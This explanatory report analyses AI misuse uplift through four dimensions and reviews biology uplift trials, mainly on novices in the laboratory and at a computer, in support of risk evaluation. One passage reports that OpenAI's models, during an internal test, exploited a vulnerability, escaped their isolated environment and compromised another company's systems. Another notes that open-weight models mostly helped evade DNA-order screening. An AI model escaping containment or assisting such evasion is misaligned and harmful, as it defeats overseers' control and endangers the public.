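# Skill, cost, volume and distribution: four dimensions of AI misuse uplift

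## What misuse uplift is and the four quantities inside it

Misuse uplift is how much an AI system adds to what someone who wants to do harm could do without it. AI companies and government testing institutes try to estimate it because general-purpose models can help with both lawful and unlawful work, and much of what a criminal could get from them was already available in libraries or through search engines.

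A model might let a beginner do something that used to take years of training, save an expert a week's work, help a gang send ten times as many messages, or put a single message in front of a million people. These changes do not always occur together, and a safeguard against one may do nothing about another. People often give estimates of misuse uplift as one number, or as a yes or no, which does not distinguish between these changes.

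The differences are clearest when we compare unlike kinds of harm. In biology, the fear is that someone could make and release a dangerous pathogen. Hackers break into computer systems to steal, spy, extort or destroy. Fraudsters trick people into handing over money or information, sometimes with a cloned voice or a faked message from a colleague. Sexual image abuse means making or sharing sexual pictures of real people, including children, without their consent.

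### Misuse, uplift and the baseline

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) defines misuse risks as those in which an AI system assists a human actor in causing harm. This definition excludes accidents and harm that AI systems cause without anyone asking them to.

"Uplift" is harder to define because organisations use the word differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several definitions. RAND, an American research institute, counts any gain in human performance from access to AI as uplift. The UK's AI Safety Institute defines it by reference to bad actors and real-world harmful tasks. OpenAI seldom uses the word, and when it does, it means the difference in performance between model versions.

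Uplift is the change in what a person can do, or in the harm that results, when AI is available, compared with a stated baseline. The baseline is what that person could do without the AI being assessed, for example with web search or an older model. This broad definition works best for comparing harms.

The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety document Anthropic published with the model, describes a trial that shows how much measured uplift depends on the baseline. Biologists with doctorates but no weapons background had up to 16 hours to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. One group had only the internet. Others had Claude Opus 4.5, the later Opus 4.6, or a version of Mythos Preview without its usual safeguards.

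People with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than the internet-only group. They averaged 4.3 critical failures, against 6.6 for Opus 4.6 users and 5.6 for Opus 4.5 users. The uplift measured from the same twelve people's work therefore depends on which group they are compared with. Nobody in any group wrote a complete protocol. The figures are rough, because each group had only six to twelve members and the Opus 4.5 group had four days to complete its hours while the others had three. Opus 4.5's better score than Opus 4.6 is therefore weak evidence that the older model helps more.

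Neither of those older models was free to download. OpenAI used downloadable models as a baseline when it released its own open-weight models, meaning models whose internal parameters anyone can copy and run. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company also ran its biology tests on other open models, and on most tests at least one of them already scored at or near the level of the larger new model. OpenAI concluded that the release was unlikely to advance the biological capabilities of open models by much. A comparison with web search would instead have measured how much open models as a class had added beyond a search engine.

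The choice of baseline matters more over a series of releases. If ten successive models each raise risk by 10 per cent, the last leaves it about 2.6 times as high as it was before the first, but comparing each model only with its predecessor would never show more than a 10 per cent increase. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes this danger, and its review of developers' safety policies found them inconsistent about which baseline they use. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, call it a "boiling frog" effect and point out how odd it would sound if an airline asked to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises a further problem with open models. A company can withdraw a closed model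 quickly, but nobody can recall released weights, so each open release permanently raises the baseline for the next.

A recent-model baseline is the right one for deciding whether a single release changes anything. Measuring how much AI has changed a danger overall requires an early, fixed baseline, so Anthropic measures biological uplift against the tools of 2023. In November 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reported that most evaluations still did not systematically compare models with the tools and models people already had.

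Uplift can be measured as a ratio or as an absolute increase. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes the ratio U = HAI / H, where HAI is what a person achieves with AI and H is what the person achieves alone. If a fraudster who wrote five convincing messages an hour now writes twenty, U is 4. If a novice could not do the task at all, H is zero and U goes to infinity, whether the novice now succeeds nine times in ten or once in a thousand. The ratio therefore works well for saved labour but badly for newly acquired ability. Ratios also hide scale. Koessler and colleagues (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, prefer absolute increases because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks.

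### The four dimensions

*Skill* is the ability a task demands. The skill floor is the least ability a person needs to complete the task, and the skill ceiling is the most that the most skilled people can achieve. AI lowers the floor for someone who knows no Spanish but uses it to write a clear letter of complaint to a landlord in Madrid.

*Marginal cost* is the money and labour needed for one more attempt once the operation is running. A professional translator could write that letter without AI. If AI cuts the job from an hour to ten minutes, it lowers her marginal cost without changing her skill.

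*Volume* is the number of attempts or outputs in a period, which equals the number of people acting multiplied by the attempts each one makes. If thirty tenants each used to send the landlord one letter a year and now send four, volume has gone from 30 to 120 letters a year.

*Distribution* is how many people or systems each attempt or output reaches. A letter that an AI drafts to a landlord has one reader, but it may have a hundred thousand if a national newspaper prints it, even though the AI did nothing to get it printed. Distribution differs from the diffusion of the tool, which is how widely the AI system is available. An image generator that runs on any phone has diffused widely even if its pictures never leave the phone.

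Skill and cost are conditions that an actor faces before doing anything, while volume and distribution describe what then happens. Inferring volume and distribution from skill and cost often fails. Lowering the skill required produces more attackers only if some people wanted to attack but lacked the ability, and cheaper attempts lead to more attempts only if cost was limiting their number.

Even skill and cost need separate measurement, as an exercise in Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 illustrates. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in using language models, designed a defence for a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists were experts in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The result about skill was that two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on scientific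 quality and feasibility. The result about labour was that the teams finished in 16 hours what graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

Both results are weaker because every team had the model. Anthropic interprets the first as a sign that access to the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage, but no group worked without AI to show how large that advantage would have been, and six teams is a small sample. The time saving depends on the graders' guess at how long the work would have taken without the model.

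### From the dimensions to expected harm

A single identity ties the four dimensions to the damage done:

**expected harm = A × n × r × p × h**

Expected harm is the average total harm over a period, say a year. The factors are these.

| Factor | Meaning | How AI could raise it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | actors who make at least one attempt | a lower skill floor or a cheaper operation lets more people in |
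| n | attempts per actor | each further attempt costs less |
| r | people or systems reached per attempt | output spreads further, or one attempt covers more targets |
| p | success rate: the chance of harm for each one reached | better work, such as a more believable message |
| h | harm per success | a higher skill ceiling, or a better choice of victim |

Volume is A × n, and distribution is r. Skill and cost have no variables of their own and act through the others. A lower skill floor mainly affects A, lower marginal cost mainly affects n, and improvements at the top of the skill range mainly affect p and h. Diffusion of the tool also affects A, since people cannot use a system they cannot get.

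The factor r is an addition to the published formulas, which usually count reach as part of another factor. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models hacking using the number of actors, attempts per actor, the probability of success and the damage per attack, while Anterola and colleagues use attack volume, success probability and harm per success. Both approaches would have to treat a break-in at one software supplier that spreads to a thousand of its customers as an unusually damaging attack. This doesn't affect the total, but it hides whether AI made the break-in worse or whether it spread because the system was already well connected.

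Keeping r separate from n requires a careful definition of one attempt. A fraudster who sends the same e-mail to 10,000 addresses at once has made one attempt with r = 10,000. If AI lets the fraudster write to each recipient individually, that becomes 10,000 attempts with r = 1. The product n × r stays the same, but p may change because a personal message fools more people. Sexual image abuse fits this scheme less well because the victim is the person in the picture, and making the picture can do harm before anyone else sees it. Each new viewer then adds to that person's harm, whereas each new recipient of a scam is a possible new victim.

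To find uplift in harm, one computes the product with AI and subtracts the product at the baseline:

**uplift in harm = (A × n × r × p × h) with AI − (A × n × r × p × h) at baseline**

Multiplying averages in this way is accurate only when the factors don't vary together, and they often do. The most capable hackers may make few attempts that each do great damage, while amateurs make many attempts that each do little, so an average over both groups describes neither. Anterola and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating the product separately for each type of attack and adding the results. Raising one factor can also change another. For example, sending many more scam messages helps filters and recipients learn to recognize them, so p falls as n rises.

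### How researchers came to divide uplift

The division predates today's chatbots. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) predicted that AI would expand the set of people who can carry out familiar attacks, the rate at which they do so, and the set of plausible targets. They based this on three properties of AI. An AI system is "efficient" in their sense if it does a task faster or more cheaply than a human, and "scalable" if more computing power or more copies let it do the task many more times. AI also spreads easily, since software and research findings are generally much easier to get hold of than hardware. As efficient systems spread, more people can carry out an attack. Scalable systems let people who were already capable of an attack carry out more of them. Together, these changes may make it worthwhile to attack targets that weren't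 worth the effort before.

Their main example was spear phishing, in which an attacker researches a particular person and writes a message tailored to them, often in the name of a friend or colleague. It works better than generic phishing but takes skilled labour, so attackers have had to choose between a few good messages and many poor ones. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to ease that trade-off, to the point where an attacker might not need to speak the victim's language. They also noted that automation can increase volume independently of skill or cost, by making attackers feel more anonymous and more distant from their victims, and so more willing to act.

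Their three widening sets correspond to A, n and, only loosely, r in the identity. The match with r is loose because a longer list of targets worth attacking does not mean that each attack reaches more people. Their argument was a forecast, conditional on defences failing to keep up.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) centres on the marginal risk of open models, meaning the risk they add beyond a baseline of closed models or earlier technology such as web search. An analyst using its framework names the threat and who poses it, describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models, looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily society could defend against it, and states the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier studies and found six incomplete. They said these six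 were insufficient to show an increase in risk, though not necessarily wrong.

Kapoor and colleagues then worked through two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software flaws, because attackers had long had other automated tools and defenders could use the same models. They judged it considerable for sexually altered images. People had made such images with ordinary photo-editing software for years, but open models could produce pictures of a specific person and were much easier for non-experts to use once someone had adapted them. People had already used these models to make vast numbers of images. This argument involves both skill and volume, though Kapoor and colleagues did not separate them.

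The judgement about software flaws has aged. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models, during an internal test, had exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, escaped their isolated environment and compromised the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* opens with that episode. Its author, Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, lists six things that an evaluation of dangerous capabilities should measure:

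1. the harmful outcome in question and the point at which it becomes feasible;
2. the actor, and the resources that actor already has;
3. the bottleneck that the model removes or weakens;
4. the change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise;
5. the human work and physical constraints that remain;
6. whether the same capability also helps defenders.

The second item is a baseline for a particular actor, and the fourth splits uplift into parts. Required expertise is skill, speed mostly affects labour and therefore cost, and reliability belongs in p. "Scale" still combines volume and distribution, although Musheno's own example shows why they should be separate. AI can generate propaganda in bulk, but political influence also needs an audience and a platform. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about manipulative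 content, which often costs more to distribute than to produce.

### Kinds of evidence

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) separates three questions about any suspected misuse: whether a system can do the task at all, how well it does it, and whether anyone uses it that way in practice. Each question needs different methods, and few methods cover more than one or two factors of the identity.

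A capability test scores a model on a task, such as answering expert-level questions or breaking into a simulated network. It measures what the model can do, but not what a person with little training could do with it. A human uplift trial measures this by randomly assigning people to work with or without AI and comparing how they do. It provides the most direct evidence on skill, though it cannot show how many people would ever try. A field experiment tests a method on people in ordinary settings, for instance by sending employees a mock phishing e-mail, so it can estimate p.

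An incident count tallies cases that victims, companies, police or journalists have reported. It is the only one of the four that measures volume in the real world, but it misses cases because offenders hide and victims keep quiet. Bengio and colleagues find that most evidence on harm from AI-generated fakes comes from incident databases, that there are few surveys of whole populations, and that embarrassment discourages people and institutions from reporting fraud. An incident count may therefore rise because there is more crime or because more of it is reported.

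## A lower skill floor: trials with novices in biology

Lack of training is the most obvious barrier to making a biological weapon. Researchers have tried to measure whether AI lets untrained people do biology that used to take years of study. Some have given novices problems to solve at a computer, some have asked them to write plans, and a few have put them in a laboratory. The results are mixed. Novices using models from mid-2025 did several times better on biology problems than novices with only the internet, but in the largest laboratory trial they were no more likely to complete the work.

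### Floor, ceiling and tacit knowledge

In biology, a lower skill floor might let more people make a known pathogen, while a higher ceiling might let a few experts design a worse one.

The same AI system can lower the skill floor and extend what experts can do. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* gives the example of AI agents, models that use software to carry out multi-step tasks. Agents can increasingly do some biological design work by themselves, so a wider range of people can use tools that once required a specialist. Experts can use the same agents to test and refine far more designs than before.

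It is unclear how much agents already widen access to specialist tools. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested seven leading models for RAND. Many scored at or near 80 per cent when asked which tool performs a given function, but every model did worse when the question was set in a realistic design scenario. The agents could operate the two tools in the study, one for predicting how viruses escape immunity and one for designing proteins, though most were not perfectly consistent. Giving them more biological detail didn't reliably help, which suggests that even a knowledgeable user would struggle to predict what information an agent needs.

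The human trials mostly concern the skill floor, and the main argument about them is over tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain by practice and find hard to pass on in writing. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), written for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, describes three kinds. "Weak" tacit knowledge is expert judgement that someone could write down but usually hasn't. "Somatic" tacit knowledge is muscle memory and other bodily skill. "Communal" tacit knowledge is held in the way a group works together. A chatbot could plausibly supply the weak kind, but it is harder to see how text could teach bodily skill.

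### The Active Site laboratory trial

A human uplift trial isolates skill by giving both randomly assigned groups the same laboratory, materials, time and goals, so that any later difference comes from the AI or from chance. But the organisers cannot study how hard it would be to get the things they provide to everyone, such as a stocked laboratory.

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the largest trial of this kind (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). It recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant methods. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. They worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the other 76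 to use the internet only. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, so refusals are unlikely to explain a weak result.

The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless stand-in that cannot replicate by itself and is generally easier to make than influenza. The organisers gave them goals but no protocols. They didn't say which materials to use, and the inventory included some that were irrelevant. Staff who judged the samples did not know which group each had come from.

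Three of the tasks formed the core sequence: keeping human cells alive over several generations (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), and producing the virus. Hong and colleagues registered completion of all three as their main outcome before the trial started. The table combines their figures with the rounded ones in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

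| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measuring tiny volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| **All three core tasks** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** |

Four people with AI and five without it completed the core sequence. Neither this difference nor the difference on any single task was statistically significant in the full groups. Cell culture came closest, with a P value of 0.059, which means that if AI made no difference, chance would produce an advantage at least that large about 6 times in 100. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the gap was wider (79.7 per cent with AI against 62.5 per cent without) and was significant at the usual 5 per cent level. That result deserves less weight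 because it covers only one of several tasks and leaves out 25 people, though about equally many from each group. AI users also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

So few people finished the harder tasks that Hong and colleagues afterwards pooled the evidence from all five tasks in one statistical model. The model's best estimate was that AI multiplies the chance of completing a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the chance by about a quarter or more than doubled it. The estimate for the core sequence was 1.32, with a similarly wide interval.

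AI users did get further before they failed. When Hong and colleagues broke the last four tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group completed each step except the final step of cloning. These 21 leads are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the fourth step of a task has also passed the first three, so an early lead carries forward. A model that accounted for the order of the steps still gave a probability of 81 to 96 per cent, depending on the task, that AI helped people progress.

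How much this partial progress matters depends on why people stopped. If they ran out of time, an AI user with six months might well finish. If they had reached a step they could not do, reaching it sooner would not lower the skill floor.

### How large an effect the trial could have missed

A trial can find no significant difference because there is none or because it had too few people to detect one. Statistical power is the chance that a trial detects an effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to complete the core sequence, a difference that about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect. Outside forecasters also overestimated how many would complete it. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 30 people with a record of accurate forecasting, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists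 for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The forecasts averaged 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it.

With completion rates near 6 per cent, the trial was much too small to detect a moderate effect. Suppose AI really doubled the rate, from 6 to 12 per cent. For an ordinary two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect, the number needed in each group is roughly

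**n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.06 × 0.94 + 0.12 × 0.88] / (0.12 − 0.06)² ≈ 350**

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5 per cent and the 0.84 sets the power at 80 per cent. The part in square brackets measures how much the results would vary by chance, and the last bracket is the size of the effect. The trial had 77 people in one group and 76 in the other. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

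The trial is strong evidence against the effect the forecasters expected. If the true rate were 27 per cent, about 21 of the 77 AI users would have completed the core sequence, but only four did.

The main outcome also depends on a small number of people. If success at cloning were unrelated to success at producing the virus, about two people in each group would have done both. Four did in one group and five in the other, which suggests that a few unusually able or determined novices account for most of the completions. The main outcome is therefore weak evidence of how AI affects an average beginner, and the results on single tasks are a better guide.

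Earlier laboratory evidence is even more limited. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reported a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, in which employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a given protein fragment, some with an AI model and some with the internet alone. The paper argues that the barrier for untrained people in biology is often skill rather than knowledge, but Hong and colleagues count the study among pilots with ten participants or fewer, too few to estimate the effect of AI.

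### Novices at a computer

The results look very different when the tasks require no lab work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology questions and computing tasks. SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, ran the study together. Ten participants had no scientific background and alternated between working with AI and working without it. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program, and each worked either with AI or without it throughout. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

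Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, or roughly three and a half times. This is still a large effect, and even the bottom of the interval is well above 1.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, novices scored 5.1 per cent without AI and 27.7 per cent with it. Expert virologists scored 22.2 per cent. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The comparison somewhat favours the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

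SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that each correct answer on the virology test represents a consensus among a few virologists, and that individual virologists were worse than expected at identifying it. Leading models are good at identifying the consensus, probably because their training text contains the views of very many experts. That could help someone whose experiment has failed, but the test describes the failure in technical language, while a novice in a laboratory has to notice the problem and work out which details to mention.

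The size of the uplift depends on the baseline here too. Novices with AI did much better than novices with a search engine on most of the tests, but on most they also did worse than the models working alone. On a molecular biology test, for example, novices with AI scored 25.3 per cent, experts 32.5 and the models alone 49.2. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap between the novices with AI and the models alone mainly to people using the models poorly.

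AI did not help novices on one task, a long virology design problem. They scored 58.2 per cent without AI and 53.4 per cent with it. Everyone had received the main scientific paper on the method, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this left the models with little to add. If they are right, much of AI's benefit on the other tasks came from helping novices find the right source. The result is shaky, though, because the organisers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

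### Trials of planning

In other trials, people write a plan for an attack or a laboratory procedure, and experts grade it. The early ones found little uplift. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that GPT-4 gave at most a mild, non-significant improvement over the internet in OpenAI's trial of 100 people. RAND, using models from the summer of 2023, found no significant difference in viability between attack plans written with and without a language model.

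By 2025 the results had begun to change. Anthropic's trials of its Claude Opus 4 model found what Zhang and colleagues call notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon, which contributed to the company's decision to release the model under stricter safeguards. Such trials were very small, with perhaps eight to ten participants.

The UK's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, reported the largest planning effect. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the institute found that non-experts with AI were almost five times more likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus than those with only the internet. The institute checked feasibility in a laboratory. It also said that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have a language model. Without a comparison group, this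 does not show uplift, since some of Active Site's novices succeeded at hard tasks with only the internet.

Amazon's trial is harder to reconcile with these. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked people with a little relevant education to plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. One group used a model from the start. Another planned without it and then used it to revise, so the researchers could distinguish help with creating a plan from help with improving one. Specialists who did not know who had used the model graded each stage, from obtaining materials to evading the authorities. The model's instructions sometimes earned ratings equal to an expert teacher's, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material improvement in the plans only for radiological weapons.

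Good instructions evidently don't guarantee that a novice will write a better plan. Differences in models, participants and grading rules could also explain why Amazon did not confirm an effect in biology while the UK institute found a fivefold one.

### Why the laboratory and computer results differ

Active Site's trial and the Scale AI and SecureBio study both used OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so the age of the models cannot explain the gap between them.

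Some of the gap comes from how the researchers measured success. Participants answering a set of questions get credit for each right answer, while those attempting the core sequence get none unless they complete all three tasks. Someone with a 50% chance at each of three independent tasks would complete all of them only one time in eight. The published figures also use different scales. Active Site's 1.4 is a ratio of success rates, while the other study's 4.16 is a ratio of odds. As an odds ratio, Active Site's cell culture result would be about 1.8 instead of 1.25.

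The rest comes from the demands of laboratory work. The usual explanation was that this work requires tacit knowledge, and that is partly right. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to handle them without contamination. Over the weeks, participants with AI lowered their estimates of how much it had helped them, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped.

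Manual skill alone doesn't explain the task-by-task results. Experts had expected cell culture to be difficult because it relies on sterile technique and a trained eye, yet more than half the internet-only group managed it, and AI users had their clearest advantage on this task. AI users had no advantage in completing molecular cloning, much of which involves choosing the right DNA pieces and reagents on a computer.

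Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to see what had gone wrong with cloning. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 had requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. Only 12 succeeded, which suggested that most had failed at the lab work. But according to the notebooks, many participants had requested the correct DNA pieces along with several wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 33 used a correct combination in their last attempt, and four of those used the wrong method to assemble it. Of the 29 people who could have succeeded, 12 did, so the success rate for the lab work was 41 per cent instead of 21.

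The models often gave incorrect advice at this stage, so better advice might have helped. The 41 per cent is probably too high an estimate for everyone, because people who chose the right pieces may also have been more careful in the laboratory. The reanalysis covers only the AI group, so it does not explain why people without AI did about as well at cloning.

The participants' limited skill with the models may also have held them back. One of the trial's organisers, writing for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, points out that such a trial measures a combination of what a model can do and how well people use it. For example, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what was wrong. However, Hong and colleagues found that people who used AI more, or uploaded more pictures, did no better at cell culture.

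### What has changed with the models of 2026

Four new frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was running. An author at METR proposes running a large trial about every six months to check whether cheaper tests of models still predict how people perform with them. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, similar to the cost of building a major biology benchmark, but a shortage of skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money.

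So far, the evidence on 2026 models and novices in the laboratory is indirect. Rodriguez and colleagues report that newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in 2025 and handle badly written questions much better. They expect future trials to find more uplift. That prediction is reasonable for the tasks Active Site used, but the cloning task was simpler than most real cloning.

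Models still fail on more complete cloning problems, and in a way that is particularly bad for beginners. *BenchBench-Cloning*, a test published in October 2026, found that frontier models could work through many of the separate operations but could not reliably combine them into a working plan. A failing plan usually looked complete and well reasoned, and only someone who already knew what the experiment required could see the mistake. An expert would therefore catch it in a routine check, while a novice would carry it into the laboratory and might then blame their own technique.

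AI agents also still have difficulty deciding what to do after a result comes in. For *LabBench*, a test published by the company Gamow Labs, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 real decisions from laboratory records, hid what the scientists had chosen, and asked AI agents for the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the grading criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they needed. The decisions came from drug discovery and genomics research, so they test judgement that someone copying a known procedure might not need.

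Even reading ordinary results differs from answering exam questions. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test of 100 routine tasks, because tests based on pictures chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguous images and conflicting observations of daily lab work.

Machines might eventually make some manual skill unnecessary. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on three computer tasks, including writing instructions for a robot that handles liquids, and every agent beat the median expert on all three. The experts were biologists who could program, and some of their errors were programming errors, so their scores partly reflect programming skill. In three further experiments, a real robot followed AI-written instructions, with a person reporting error messages back to the model, and assembled the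 DNA correctly each time. The robot did the pipetting that a novice would have had to learn, but someone still had to own the robot, stock it and set it up.

### From higher scores to an outbreak

A novice who scores higher with AI is not yet a person who could start an outbreak. Several further claims have to be true.

The higher scores matter only if they carry over to the laboratory. Active Site's results suggest that for mid-2025 models they carried over weakly. People using the models progressed further and may have done somewhat better at single tasks. The effect on the whole sequence could have been zero, or a doubling that the trial was too small to detect. Newer models give better advice, so the present effect is probably larger, but nobody can infer its size from benchmark scores.

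People must also acquire the skills that advice can't replace. Chan and colleagues conclude from the laboratory trials that tacit knowledge and physical work remain substantial barriers. They also summarise a 2025 argument by Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey that assessments of AI models had understated the danger by exaggerating these barriers. Brent and McKelvey showed that models could accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. This is good evidence that models can supply the necessary information, but it does not show what share of untrained people could follow the advice successfully.

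Jia and colleagues estimate that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without. They estimate weeks to months for running a procedure in the right order and recognising common failures, months to years for adapting a procedure to local conditions, and years for diagnosing a new kind of failure. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills, and they point to the 7,500 students who enter an international biological engineering competition each year. These students usually have teachers and a laboratory, so they are an imperfect model of someone working alone in secret.

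Active Site's internet-only group is better evidence, and it supports part of the argument. Within eight weeks and without a teacher, 78 per cent learned to measure small volumes accurately and 55 per cent kept cells alive, while fewer than one in five managed cloning or virus production. Calling all these skills "tacit knowledge" hides how much they differ in difficulty. But the skills that novices can learn from videos are part of the baseline without AI. If Jia and colleagues are right about those skills, biology is more dangerous than many people assume, with or without AI, and AI can help less at those steps. Its uplift would have to come from planning, choosing materials and troubleshooting.

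The trials also left out several parts of a real attempt. Active Site's participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or avoid attention, and they practised the steps as separate tasks, with a virus chosen for being safe and relatively easy. A real attempt would also involve larger-scale production and release. Each of these additional requirements is another chance to fail. The planning trials suggest that AI could help with some of them, but no laboratory trial has measured that help.

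The people near the threshold may have some training rather than being novices. Chan and colleagues suggest that someone with basic university training in biology could gain more from AI than a complete beginner, because they can ask precise questions and spot bad answers. Active Site's data don't settle this. Prior experience made no detectable difference to AI's effect on cell culture, but everyone in the trial had little experience. METR's author expects trials with experts to be substantially harder to run, since experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define.

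Would-be attackers must also be able to get models to help them. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, 89.6 per cent of participants with AI access gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. More recent models refuse more often in some areas. When Liu and colleagues asked for help evading DNA suppliers' checks on orders, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every time, while the open-weight models in the test mostly complied. The effective skill floor may therefore depend on the most capable model that will answer, which is not always the most capable model available.

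Finally, some of the people who gain the ability must want to use it, and what they release must spread. The trials provide no estimate of either, because all the participants were paid to take part and worked with harmless material. Researchers have mainly forecasts of how many people would try, which is a question of volume. Whether a release grows into an outbreak depends on how contagious the pathogen is.

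## A lower skill floor: hacking, fraud and image abuse

Biologists can put novices in a laboratory and count how many complete a task. In hacking, fraud and image abuse, much of the evidence on skill comes from investigations of real crimes and from people who deal with those crimes. It often shows that an offender with little apparent skill achieved a lot with AI, but it is less clear whether AI gave the offender a new ability or only saved time.

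### Telling skill from saved labour

AI lowers the skill floor when it lets someone do a task they could not have done even once unaided, given enough time. If they could have done it, AI only saved them labour, which is a matter of cost. The professional translator could have written the letter to the Madrid landlord without AI, so AI lowered the skill floor only for the tenant who knows no Spanish.

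"Unaided" here means without AI but with everything else in the baseline, such as a search engine or other people's software. "Enough time" has to mean time to do the work, not to retrain, because almost anyone could become a competent programmer in five years. The result must also be of the same standard. Making a convincing fake photograph is a different task from making a clumsy one, and a person may be able to make only the clumsy one unaided.

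Experiments with a time limit can confuse a lower skill floor with saved time. Suppose a novice needs twelve hours to break into a practice system alone and five hours with AI. In an eight-hour trial, the novice fails without AI and succeeds with it, which looks like a lower skill floor even though the AI only saved seven hours. Recording speed as well as completion helps separate the two. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) describes a Meta study of its Llama 3 model that measured how many phases of practice break-ins 62 employees completed and how long each phase took. Half of the employees were experts in attacking computer systems. But everyone had only an hour with a search engine and then an hour with the AI, so practice gained in the first hour could look like help from the model.

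### Novice hackers in controlled studies

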